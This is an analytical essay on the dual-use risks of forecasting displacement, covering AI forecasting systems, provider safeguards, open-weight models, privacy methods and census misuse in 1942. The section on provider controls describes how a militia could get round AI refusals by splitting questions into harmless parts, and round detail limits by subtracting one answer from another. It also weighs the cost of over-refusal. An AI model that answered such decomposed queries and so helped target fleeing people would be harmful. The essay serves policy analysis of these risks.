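Zimbabwe's experience suggests two limits to this test. Many farmers there changed their decisions because they had misunderstood the forecast. The argument also depends on the forecast leaving farmers' other options unchanged. If a bank reads the same forecast and withdraws a loan, a farmer may change plans and still be worse off than if nobody had seen it. The bank's reaction plays the same role as the road closure in the invented refugee example, and a more accurate forecast could lead the bank to react more strongly.

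### What would have helped

Zimbabwe's small farmers had heard the drought warning repeatedly on the radio, so publishing it more widely would probably have done little for them on its own. They needed someone to explain that a 50 percent chance of poor rains also meant a 50 percent chance of adequate rains. They were able to understand probability: when Patt tested almost 100 farmers with betting games on a roulette wheel, their choices improved with practice.

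Earlier access to forecasts would have helped some of them. A forecast that passed through national, provincial and local meetings could take weeks to reach farmers, who by then had bought their seed. Orlove and Tosteson also cite observers who said that Zimbabwe's weather service had pressed a regional centre to weaken drought forecasts and postpone them until the government was ready to act. Such delays hurt small farmers most, since large farmers can read foreign forecasts online. But getting a forecast earlier does little for someone who cannot afford different seed or find another job.

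People in that position need money, seed or work along with the forecast. Peru's flood defences were unevenly spread, but building them gave local people jobs even if the forecast floods never came. India prepared for the 2026 El Niño partly by updating its farming plans for 150 to 200 high-risk districts (Shagun, 2026, *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact*). The agriculture minister said farmers should receive "immediate alternatives, advice and support" (Terra Daily, *India braces for El Nino-linked dry conditions*).

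Governments could also share the risk that makes banks stop lending. In the invented loan example, the bank would break even if the state promised to pay it $20 whenever the rains were poor, which would cost the state an average of $10 per loan. The farmer would still owe money after a failed harvest, so it might be better for the state to pay part of the farmer's debt directly, or to limit the guarantee to loans for drought-tolerant seed.

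## AI systems that forecast on request

Farmers in Ceará could not get seed until a state agency forecast enough rain, but people can use a general-purpose AI forecaster without going through an agency. Such a forecaster is a language-model system that estimates the probability of almost any event a user asks about. Suppose fighting is moving towards a town of 20,000 people. An aid agency asks how many residents will leave next week so that it can put water and trucks along their route. A militia asks the same question so that it can set up a checkpoint there. Both may get the same answer, even though no humanitarian organisation has made a forecast or decided whether to publish one.

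### How a language-model forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary models such as ChatGPT or Claude with a program around them, known as a scaffold, that takes the model through a long research process, as Alexander explained in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one that they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. For the town, a system of this kind would work roughly like this:

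1. The user asks something with a clear answer, such as whether more than 2,000 people will leave between Monday and Sunday. Repeating the question with other numbers gives a range.
2. Several copies of the model search news reports independently. Each chooses its next search in light of what it has already found.
3. Each copy estimates a base rate, meaning how often such things have happened before. If more than 2,000 people left in six out of ten similar weeks elsewhere, it might start at 60 percent and adjust for the latest news.
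4. A supervisor, which is another copy of the model, looks for disagreements between the forecasts, runs more searches to settle them and combines the results.
5. A formula corrects the combined forecast for the model's usual errors.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final one, it did worse than a simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when they told it to check the disputed facts first.

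A much simpler version also works fairly well. The forecasting website Metaculus gives its own test bots a news summary and a single prompt. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could be no or yes. The model then gives a percentage.

The final correction is needed because language models hedge. Alur and colleagues found that a model may give 60 percent to an event whose true probability is 85 percent. One remedy is to raise the odds to a power *a*, which developers choose by checking past forecasts:

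*p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)]ᵃ*

In an invented example, four copies of the model give chances of 55, 60, 70 and 75 percent that more than 2,000 people will leave. The average is 65 percent, or odds of about 1.86 to 1. If *a* is 2, squaring the odds gives 3.45 to 1, so the corrected forecast is about 78 percent.

The Brier score, which Henningsen used for the UNHCR displacement model, shows whether the correction helped. For a single forecast it is *(p − y)²*, where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If more than 2,000 people leave, the corrected forecast scores (0.78 − 1)² = 0.05, better than the plain average's 0.12. Otherwise it scores 0.61, worse than the average's 0.42. The correction therefore improves the expected score only if events like this happen more than about 71 percent of the time.

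Searching for evidence improves AI forecasts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, letting them see only material published before that date. It converted Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50. Without searching, the best model scored 55. Searching raised all eight models' scores, by 3.4 points on average, and the top five reached 57 or 58. Models that read more pages generally gained more.

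Those scores are still modest. The best model had about 31 percent less error than someone who always answers 50 percent, and the models did worse than that person on about a quarter of the questions. They sometimes trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, and could easily make the same mistake with rumours about a town under threat.

### Results against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets. According to Epoch AI, software generates the rest from databases, including ACLED, a record of armed conflict.

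The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). In the later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute extrapolated the trend and expected the best model to match superforecasters in November 2026, give or take about a year.

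In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the top system, from the company Cassi AI. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the superforecasters' favour would appear about 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent. These results are consistent with equal skill but don't rule out a small human lead.

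The human forecasts in the comparison are old and fairly limited. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers who set up the comparison gave each person 20 of the 200 questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

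Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI matches them. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), it pointed out that superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions that spring, against 0.059 for the best AI (lower is better). By July, Cassi's system had overtaken the superforecasters on those questions. The firm replied in *Not So Fast* that no language model had equalled its forecasters in its work for clients, though it admitted the sample was small.

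A more important objection for the town is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters had not either. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the price, but there is no betting market on how many people will leave a small town in Sudan.

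Metaculus avoids this problem by hiding its professional forecasters' predictions from the bots. It scores a team of the best bots against a team of ten professionals ("Pros"), with zero meaning that the teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind. The table lists the main results since then.

| Test | Questions or participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, April–June 2025 | 93 questions | Bots behind by 20.03 points; a clear win for the Pros |
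| Metaculus, January–April 2026 | 99 questions shared with the Pros, out of 297 | Bots behind by 1.25 points; too close to call |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | Ten Pros against the top ten bots | Bots behind by 0.26 points; too close to call |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Human forecasts from 2024, on 200 questions | Best AI system about level with superforecasters |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | 54 questions linked to the prediction market Polymarket | Leading models about level with the market |

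Wilson reports the spring and summer results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In the summer, four of the ten individual Pros beat every bot. But de Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot led the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, on 20 August 2026, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

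Most users do not have the best forecasting bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament finished 12 points behind the Pros. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, which would put them close to the Pros by early 2027.

### Tests on war and hunger

Good scores on general forecasting questions do not show that a system can forecast violence or displacement. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on conflicts in 22 countries. The models had to forecast whether deaths over the next 30 days would be more than 30 percent above their recent level. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 cases.

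Nemkova used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of escalations that the forecaster caught. A forecaster who always predicts escalation catches all 132 but is right only 20 percent of the time, which gives an F1 score of 0.33, the same as GPT-4o's. Llama scored 0.37. A simple statistical model scored 0.40 using only recent figures on violence, without being told which country they came from.

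The language models seem to have based their forecasts on countries' reputations. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least news coverage relative to their level of violence, including Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed the five escalations that occurred there.

This was a harsh test, because the language models received only a country's name and the dates. But when Nemkova added three months of conflict counts, their overall scores fell to 0.25 for Llama and 0.17 for GPT-4o. Neither model could search for news, and both are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how today's systems would do.

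Nemkova's figures on news coverage are more useful for judging current systems. Israel had about 64 English-language articles for each recorded conflict event, while Myanmar had 0.29. A system that improves by reading more pages will have much less to read about a town in Myanmar, unless it can use local-language reports.

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier test with GPT-4. Giving the model recent news and death counts cut its average error for Iran from 176 deaths a month to 97, but raised it for Somalia from 326 to 363.

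Newer models can reason about a war as it unfolds. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examines how leading models analysed the first weeks of the 2026 war in the Middle East, which began after their training had ended. Their analyses often focused on incentives and material limits rather than political rhetoric. Their early forecasts were that the war would be contained quickly, but later ones differed. Reasoning well about governments' strategy is also a different skill from predicting how many families will take a particular road.

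Anyone can already query an automated hunger forecaster, although it is not a language model. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) combines rainfall, vegetation, conflict, food prices, food consumption and past IPC classifications into a probability of severe food insecurity. The forecasts are free, and other software can read them directly. Pedersen set the inputs' starting weights himself and acknowledges that he has not yet shown that the probabilities are well calibrated.

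None of these tests measured how well an AI system predicts how many people will leave one town in one week. Even the Danish Refugee Council's AHEAD model, which covers whole provinces, made much larger errors when displacement rose sharply. A chatbot working from a few news reports would probably do worse.

That would have both benefits and drawbacks for the people in the town. If the militia cannot get a good forecast from an AI system, it may learn something new from an aid agency's forecast, so the agency can protect people by keeping that forecast private. This protection will weaken as AI systems improve.

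### What changes when there is no publisher

The most obvious change is that forecasts cost less. Alexander points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, by which time the people in the town would have left. Cheaper forecasts make the most difference to small charities and militias, which, unlike large governments, usually could not pay analysts to do this work.

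By asking repeatedly, a user can also get more detail than a published forecast gives. A published forecast might give one number for the town. The militia could ask about five possible numbers of people on each of four roads on each of seven days, which makes 140 questions. The aid agency might ask the same questions to decide where to send its trucks. Many of the answers would rest on the same few news reports, so they would look more precise than they were. If they trusted the answers, the militia might watch the wrong road and the aid agency might send its water there.

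Users can add information that no publisher has. A militia's scouts may have counted loaded carts at the edge of town, and an aid agency may have heard from local committees which families are packing. The militia or the agency could enter this and get a better forecast than one based on public news.

Users can also ask how their own plans would change the outcome. The aid agency might ask how many people would stay if it delivered food on Monday, or the militia might ask how many would leave if it shelled the market. Alexander reports that several forecasting companies already offer such conditional forecasts. He also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told him that the systems were probably still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

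A system that learns from past cases can also overestimate the effect of an action. If militias mostly shell towns that people are already fleeing, those cases will show a lot of flight after shelling, even where the shelling added little to it. Alexander describes a proposed solution, which is to ask the system about many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the action. Human forecasters would take far too long to do this, but an AI system could do it quickly. Nobody has published a study of how well it works.

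Secrecy changes who can respond to a forecast. Residents of Abyei could in principle read the same satellite warnings as Sudan's army. If the militia gets its forecast in a private chat, residents don't know it exists and can't choose another road because of it, and outside experts can't correct it. If the checkpoint then turns people back, nobody outside the militia will know that a forecast contributed. But residents with a phone and a connection can also ask an AI system themselves, so they no longer depend on an aid agency to warn them.

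### What a provider can control

The company that runs the model can take over some of the publisher's role. It can check customers, forbid certain uses, refuse questions, limit the detail of answers and review its logs.

Customer checks work best when a forecasting service has few users and knows them, as EUMigraTool did. They are much weaker for a chatbot that anyone with an email address can use. The militia could also pose as a charity or go through a reseller. Several bots that Metaculus tested reached their models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many providers, so the provider may know little about who is asking.

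The providers' written rules mostly protect individuals. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred customers from monitoring or profiling people without authorisation, and from automating important decisions about migration without human review. Customers also needed the company's approval for national security or intelligence work. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy barred customers from tracking a person's location without consent, for example for battlefield management or predictive policing. But from 2024 Anthropic let selected government agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence, including for advance warning of military activity. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue weapons or surveillance that violates international norms.

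Such rules do not clearly cover a forecast of how many people will leave a town, because it tracks no particular person, and a border force that used it to place patrols would not be automating a decision about any one migrant. The EU's AI Act has the same gap. A general ban on using a model for violence would cover the militia, but the provider could enforce the ban only if it knew or guessed what the militia was planning.

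Refusals tend to depend on the topic of a question. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol only for probabilities, but the models declined to answer some questions, mostly political ones. Refusals were also the main reason for missing forecasts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), which used ordinary questions from ForecastBench.

Users can get around a refusal by splitting the question into smaller ones. Cassi's system already splits questions to improve accuracy, generating smaller questions and search queries before it forecasts. The militia could ask separately about bus fares, rain, closed markets and the state of a bridge. Each question is harmless on its own, and a provider that refused them all would be useless to almost everyone.

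Limits on detail have a similar weakness. Suppose a provider allows forecasts for a whole town but not for a neighbourhood. The militia could ask how many people will leave the town, then how many will leave from everywhere except the northern quarter. If the answers are 3,000 and 1,800, the militia has an estimate of 1,200 for the northern quarter. The provider could refuse the second question, but only if it noticed the connection to the first.

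That requires reviewing logs. A reviewer who saw 140 questions about the roads out of one town would have good reason to look closer, and could suspend the account if the user had also asked where to place machine guns. Without such a clue, the reviewer could not tell the militia's questions from those of an aid agency planning its deliveries. As with EUMigraTool, the log would not show what the user did with the answers.

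Logs also create a risk. If an aid agency asks every day about a particular valley, its questions show where it expects people to hide. A government that obtained the logs, by court order or hacking, could learn this without making any forecast. A provider that keeps detailed logs to catch militias should therefore limit how long it keeps them and who may read them.

### What refusals cost

A provider that tries to stop militias from using its forecasts will also refuse some aid workers. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users ask about people fleeing towns at war. Ten of them want to do harm, and the other 990 are aid workers, journalists, researchers or residents. A filter that refuses 90 percent of the harmful users and 10 percent of the others would stop nine harmful users and 99 legitimate ones, or 11 legitimate users for each harmful one.

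Turning away the 99 might be justified if each of the nine harmful users would otherwise trap thousands of people on a road, but not if the nine can easily get a forecast elsewhere, because the filter would then protect nobody.

Refusing forecast requests would hurt small local groups more than large agencies. The Danish Refugee Council has its own models and UNHCR has its own analysts, so a refusal would only inconvenience them. A group of local volunteers has neither, and might have used a forecast to decide how much water to store. The volunteers are also less likely to have registration papers that a provider would accept as proof of identity.

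A system could reduce the harm by refusing fewer questions and limiting the detail in its answers. If asked about the town, it could give the wide range of totals that the evidence supports, explain what water and shelter that many people would need, and leave out when they are likely to be on each road. The aid agency would lose some detail but could still prepare. The militia would learn less than it wanted, though even a total could help it decide whether to set up a checkpoint.

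### Open-weight models

All these controls depend on the provider running the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer doesn't see users' questions and can't suspend anyone's access. It may forbid harmful uses in a licence, but a militia has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Users can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses requests.

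Two of the five leading models in Wang and colleagues' test, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are open-weight. Once all of the models could search, these two scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, mainly because they read more pages and gained more from searching.

The scaffold is also easy to get. The best open-source bot in the spring Metaculus tournament came 11th out of 173, and its developer lets anyone copy and change the code. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 tournament and concluded that, once everyone was using a leading model, differences between scaffolds mattered much more than the choice of model.

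A militia would still need someone who could set up the system and, for the largest open-weight models, expensive computers, though it could rent these. It would also need fresh information. Without search, even the best model in Wang and colleagues' test did little better than answering 50 percent to every question. Companies that sell news archives, satellite images or search results could therefore still check their customers, but they would find it hard to stop a militia from reading ordinary news, and they have no control over what its own scouts report.

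Aid agencies have good reasons to want open-weight models too. An agency that runs its own copy can ask about a valley where people are hiding without sending the question to a company abroad. It also keeps the tool if a provider changes its rules. Banning open-weight models would remove these benefits and do nothing about the copies people have already downloaded.

### When a state rejects a supplier's limits

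A provider may also face a customer much more powerful than a militia. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court after a dispute over how the US military could use Claude, though the dispute did not concern humanitarian forecasts. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

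In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

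The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The concern is understandable, since an army does not want a supplier to be able to change its tools during a war. But a provider needs some of that ability to enforce a purpose limit. It cannot stop a border force from misusing forecasts unless it can restrict the model or cut off access.

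The case involved one company and one country's courts, and providers elsewhere might have more or less protection. But it shows that a government may punish a provider for insisting on limits, which could make other providers less willing to ask for them. A provider can still refuse to sell, but a state that wanted to forecast arrivals at its border could then buy from a competitor with looser terms, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider would see the questions.

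## Publishing less detail: what aggregation and delay protect

An aid agency can decide how much detail to publish in its own forecasts, though it cannot control what a militia learns from an AI system. Statistics offices have long withheld parts of their census results, or made them less precise, to protect the people who answered. These methods hide individuals well but do much less for a group travelling together, because soldiers can stop people on a road without knowing who they are.

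### Ways to publish less

In an invented example, an agency expects 3,000 people from four villages to leave a valley by its only road in the second week of June. It could publish less detail in several ways.

| Method | What the agency publishes | What an observer can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial aggregation | 9,000 people will leave the province that week | Which valley and road they will leave by |
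| Temporal aggregation | 3,400 people will leave the valley between April and June | Which week most of them will leave |
| Demographic aggregation | 3,000 people, with no breakdown | How many are children or belong to a persecuted minority |
| Suppression of small counts | "Fewer than 10" members of a minority, when the number is 4 | The exact size of a very small group |
| k-anonymity | Only descriptions that fit at least *k* people | Which of those people a record describes |
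| Differential privacy | 2,999 or 3,002, after adding random noise | Whether a particular person is in the data |
| Delayed release | The full forecast, in July | Anything, until the people have left |

Suppression is easy to get wrong. If the agency replaces the 4 with "fewer than 10", it also has to hide either the total of 3,000 or the 2,996 who belong to the majority, because anyone who has both figures can find the missing number by subtraction.

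An agency could go further and never collect the sensitive detail. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a study of how governments have used population data to persecute people, calls this the ultimate safeguard. The Netherlands removed religion from its census and population register soon after the Second World War. But agencies cannot always predict which details are sensitive, because persecutors sometimes choose their victims by unexpected criteria, such as living in a city or being able to read. Some vulnerable groups also want detailed statistics because these help them prove discrimination. Aid agencies need some personal details too, such as people's ages to work out how much baby food to send.

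### 3,000 people on one road

A dataset is k-anonymous if every record matches at least *k* − 1 others on the details an observer could use to recognise someone, such as age, sex and village. The valley forecast gives all 3,000 people the same description, so it is k-anonymous for any *k* up to 3,000. Data publishers often accept a *k* of 5 or 10.

But the 3,000 will all be on the road that week, and that is the one fact a militia wants. If nearly everyone in the valley is leaving, someone who knows that a family lives there can infer its plans without finding its record. Privacy researchers call this a homogeneity attack.

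Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Adding or removing any one person may change the probability of each possible result by a factor of at most *e^ε*, so a smaller *ε* (epsilon) means more protection. For a simple count, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The standard deviation of the noise is

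*σ = √2 / ε*

If *ε* is 1, the factor is about 2.7 and the standard deviation is about 1.4 people. The noise is larger than 5 people less than 1 percent of the time, so the published figure will almost always be between 2,995 and 3,005. Nobody can tell from that figure whether a particular shopkeeper is in the count, but the militia will send as many fighters to the road as it would if it had the exact count. The forecast's error would probably be much larger than the noise. At 15 percent, the average for the Danish Refugee Council's AHEAD model in Burkina Faso, it would be 450 people.

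The agency could add enough noise to hide the whole group. To protect all 3,000 people together as well as it protected one person before, it would have to multiply the noise by 3,000, which raises the standard deviation to about 4,200. The published figure would then be below zero about 18 percent of the time and above 6,000 another 18 percent of the time. Neither the militia nor a charity deciding how much water to send would learn much from it.

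Differential privacy protects people whose records go into a calculation, and the valley's residents may not be in any dataset yet. An agency could sensibly use it to protect refugees whose records it used to train a displacement model. It would not protect the next people to flee, who face the kind of group harm that the EU's data protection authority described in 2019.

### One district this week or the whole country this quarter

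Aggregation protects a group better than noise does because it can hide the road and the date, but aid workers then lose those details too. The table compares an invented forecast for one border district in one week with one for the whole country over three months.

| | District and week | Country and quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 3,000 people will leave this district next week | 40,000 people will leave the country by the end of June |
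| Aid agency can | Send water, trucks and doctors to the right road | Set a budget, order tents and hire staff |
| Border force can | Move guards and drones to one crossing | Ask for more guards, tighten visa rules or press a neighbouring country to stop people |

With only the national forecast, the aid agency no longer knows which warehouse to fill or when to send the trucks, and the border force no longer knows where to wait. If the country has 20 border districts, there are 260 combinations of district and week in a 13-week quarter, and a patrol that chose one at random would probably miss the people from the valley.

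An aid agency can make up for some of the lost detail by keeping supplies in a central store and sending them once people appear. The supplies will arrive late but still be useful, whereas a late patrol may find nobody to stop. This favours publishing coarse forecasts, unless the border force has its own surveillance.

In the earlier road-closure example, a detailed forecast helped 1,500 people and a closed road stranded 5,000, so publishing did net harm to 500 people if it raised the chance of closure by 0.4. A coarser forecast that helps only 900 people but raises the chance of closure by just 0.1 has a net benefit of 400 people. But if the border force has good surveillance, either version may raise the chance by only 0.05. The net benefit is then 1,250 people for the detailed forecast and 650 for the coarse one, so aggregation leaves 600 people without help and doesn't make closure less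 likely.

Hiding the date gives little protection if the place is still known. A militia that holds the valley road with 30 fighters uses 210 fighter-days in a week and 2,730 in a quarter. The extra manpower might deter a small militia, but not an army that already has a post there. Coarse forecasts can also lead to broader coercion. A government that expects 40,000 people but doesn't know where they will cross might close every crossing, including those unrelated to the forecast.

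### Census tables and the removal of Japanese Americans

In 1942, US officials used population totals without names to help remove people of Japanese ancestry from their homes. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order that led to the removals that February, about two months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The government eventually held some 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry in camps, according to LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*.

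Seltzer, a statistician, and Anderson, a historian, divide population data into three kinds. Macrodata are totals for large areas, such as states or big cities. Mesodata are totals for areas small enough to guide an operation on the ground. Microdata describe individuals. How small the areas must be for mesodata depends on the place and the operation. A count of minority residents in a small village may be enough to plan a raid, but in a large city the police would need counts for each neighbourhood or block.

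The Census Bureau published its first special table on people of Japanese ancestry two days after Pearl Harbor, using answers to the race question in the 1940 census. In January 1942 it gave tables for individual census tracts, each roughly the size of a neighbourhood, to the army on the West Coast. In late February it sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removals. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block.

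None of this required the bureau to release names, so it could provide the tract tables without a change in the law. Seltzer and Anderson report general agreement that the bureau's help broke the spirit, if not the letter, of its confidentiality promises. The bureau apologised in 2000.

Congress suspended the protection of individual census answers in March 1942. The Second War Powers Act let the Commerce Secretary give other agencies individual records for use "in connection with the conduct of the war" (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*). The suspension lasted until 1947. Even before Congress took up the act, the Census Bureau's director, J. C. Capt, had indicated that he was willing to ignore the confidentiality law to help defence officials check information on individual Japanese Americans.

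President William Howard Taft promised that answering the 1910 census would harm nobody. During the First World War, officials used individual answers from that census to find and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. They argued that Taft's promise did not have the force of law.

For decades the Census Bureau maintained that it had never released individual records of Japanese Americans. Okamura notes in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the federal commission on the wartime removals, that since the 1960 census the bureau had publicly cited its supposed refusal to give names to the War Department in 1942. In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson presented documents showing that it had given names to the Treasury Department. The Treasury Secretary asked on 4 August 1943 for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, and the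 bureau supplied them within seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the list had 79 names and was for a Secret Service investigation into threats against the president.

This disclosure was legal at the time. It came after the West Coast removals and concerned a different part of the country, so it does not show that the army used census names to round people up. A quick reply to a cabinet member is also weak evidence of earlier disclosures, although Seltzer thought it suggested a well-established practice. Kincannon (2009), in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*, accused the two researchers of confusing disorganised archives with a conspiracy. The warning about gaps in the record is fair, but the 1943 request and reply survive.

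It is harder to say how much difference the tables made. The army could have found many Japanese American neighbourhoods without them and would probably have carried out the removals anyway. Seltzer and Anderson accept that withholding data may not stop an abuse, but argue that it can slow the abuse and make it less complete.

Seltzer and Anderson's strongest evidence concerns records of individuals. During the German occupation, the Dutch population register helped officials find Jews, and 73 percent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 percent of Jews in Belgium and 25 percent in France. The three countries also differed in other ways, but within the Netherlands, Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many of the refugees had avoided registration. Keeping names out of a dataset can save lives,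 even though the group as a whole remains exposed.

The bureau's current promise still focuses on individuals. *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (2022) quotes a 2020 census fact sheet, which tells people that their answers can only be used to produce statistics and "cannot be used against you in any way". The tract tables and block maps of 1942 were also statistics, so a promise to produce only statistics would not have ruled them out.

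According to Fordham University, after the attacks of September 2001 the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans from the 2000 census, broken down by zip code. A bureau official later said the information was already public. If so, refusing the request would have protected nobody, and the bureau could have withheld the detail only by leaving it out when it first published the results.

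### UNHCR's forecasts for squares of Africa

Displacement forecasts are now detailed enough to raise the same problem. Unlike Henningsen's country-level index, UNHCR's newer model, CLIFDEW-GRID, divides 25 countries in West, Central and East Africa into 6,225 squares, each about 55 kilometres on a side. UNHCR's *Predicting forced displacement in the context of climate change* (2026) explains how the model works.

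UNHCR trained the model on its registration records of refugees and asylum seekers, which list each person's age, gender, ethnic group and place of origin. It turned these records into monthly counts of people who had fled abroad from each square. The counts exclude people who fled within their own country. The model combines the counts with about 180 variables, including rainfall, food shortages, fighting, roads and the territories of ethnic groups, according to UNHCR's *Modelling Gridded Forced Displacement Across Africa*. It then forecasts whether 0 to 10, 11 to 500 or more than 500 people will flee from each square one, three and six months ahead.

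UNHCR reports that the model was about 99 percent accurate for small movements and 85 percent for medium ones on test data. High accuracy for small movements was easier to achieve because nobody left in about 90 percent of the monthly records. The model predicted just over half of the large movements and was more likely to miss one than to raise a false alarm.

The output already leaves out names, and the squares where people had fled at some point since 2000 had 320,000 residents on average. The lowest band works like suppression of small counts, since a reader can't tell whether 10 people will leave or none. The highest band hides the size of large movements, so the 3,000 people from the valley would look the same as 30,000. UNHCR says it chose the bands to match different levels of humanitarian response and to handle data that are mostly zeros, so any protection they give seems to be a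 side effect.

A forecast for a grid square can still reveal the route people may take when they flee. UNHCR suggests that agencies place supplies "along routes that lead from those grid cells". In a dry area with one good road to the border, an armed group would know where to wait for them. The forecasts also give no breakdown by ethnic group, but a reader can compare them with a map of ethnic territories like the one the model uses. If almost everyone in a square is Nuer, for example, the reader can tell that the forecast is about the Nuer. UNHCR notes that Dinka and Nuer communities meet in one of the areas it examines closely, on the border between Sudan and South Sudan.

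UNHCR keeps its regular forecasts on an internal dashboard. The public report includes a map of the forecast for February 2025. UNHCR made that forecast in August 2024 and published it at least ten months after the month it covered. Together, restricting access and publishing late give substantial protection in practice, though UNHCR does not present them as safeguards. Its advice on using the model covers errors and the need to check forecasts with local communities, but doesn't appear to include rules against misuse.

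It is also unclear who will get the forecasts. UNHCR's *CLIFDEW-GRID*, the project's web page, says the index will support "partners and governments" but does not explain who can open the dashboard. UNHCR demonstrated it in Nairobi in November 2025 at a meeting attended by officials from Kenya, Ethiopia, Somalia and Chad (UNHCR, *Climate and Displacement Workshop*, 2025), but those officials may not have accounts.

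Such governments have good reasons to want the forecasts. Kenya hosts almost 900,000 refugees and asylum seekers, many of them from Somalia. UNHCR's *Related events and conferences* reports that staff at Dadaab, a large group of refugee camps in Kenya, discussed using forecasts for southern Somalia to prepare for new arrivals. A quarterly forecast for all of Somalia would be much less useful to them, because people from northern Somalia may go elsewhere. But a government that wanted to keep Somalis out could also use the forecasts for southern Somalia to decide when to reinforce the border.

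### When a forecast goes out of date

Delay works best when a forecast loses its value to an attacker sooner than to a protector. In the valley example, the militia must learn of the journey before it ends to stop people on the road. If an agency publishes the forecast a day after the last families leave, the militia gets it too late to do that. The agency can still use the forecast to plan food and shelter for the following months, although by then it could also count the people who have arrived.

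The delay does the most harm on the road itself, where trucks and water are no use once everyone has passed. The agency has to order supplies well before June. Residents are harmed even more than the agency, since they can't use a late warning to leave early or choose another time. A month's delay would have made the January 2012 images of Sudanese army positions less useful to rebels, but also to families deciding whether to take the road past those positions.

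Some information stays useful to an attacker after people have left. A militia that learns in July which villages emptied in June can loot the houses, take the land or look for those who stayed behind. Information about where people live can also go out of date slowly. In the 1942 case, the army used block maps based on a census that was almost two years old, and they were still useful because most people had not moved.

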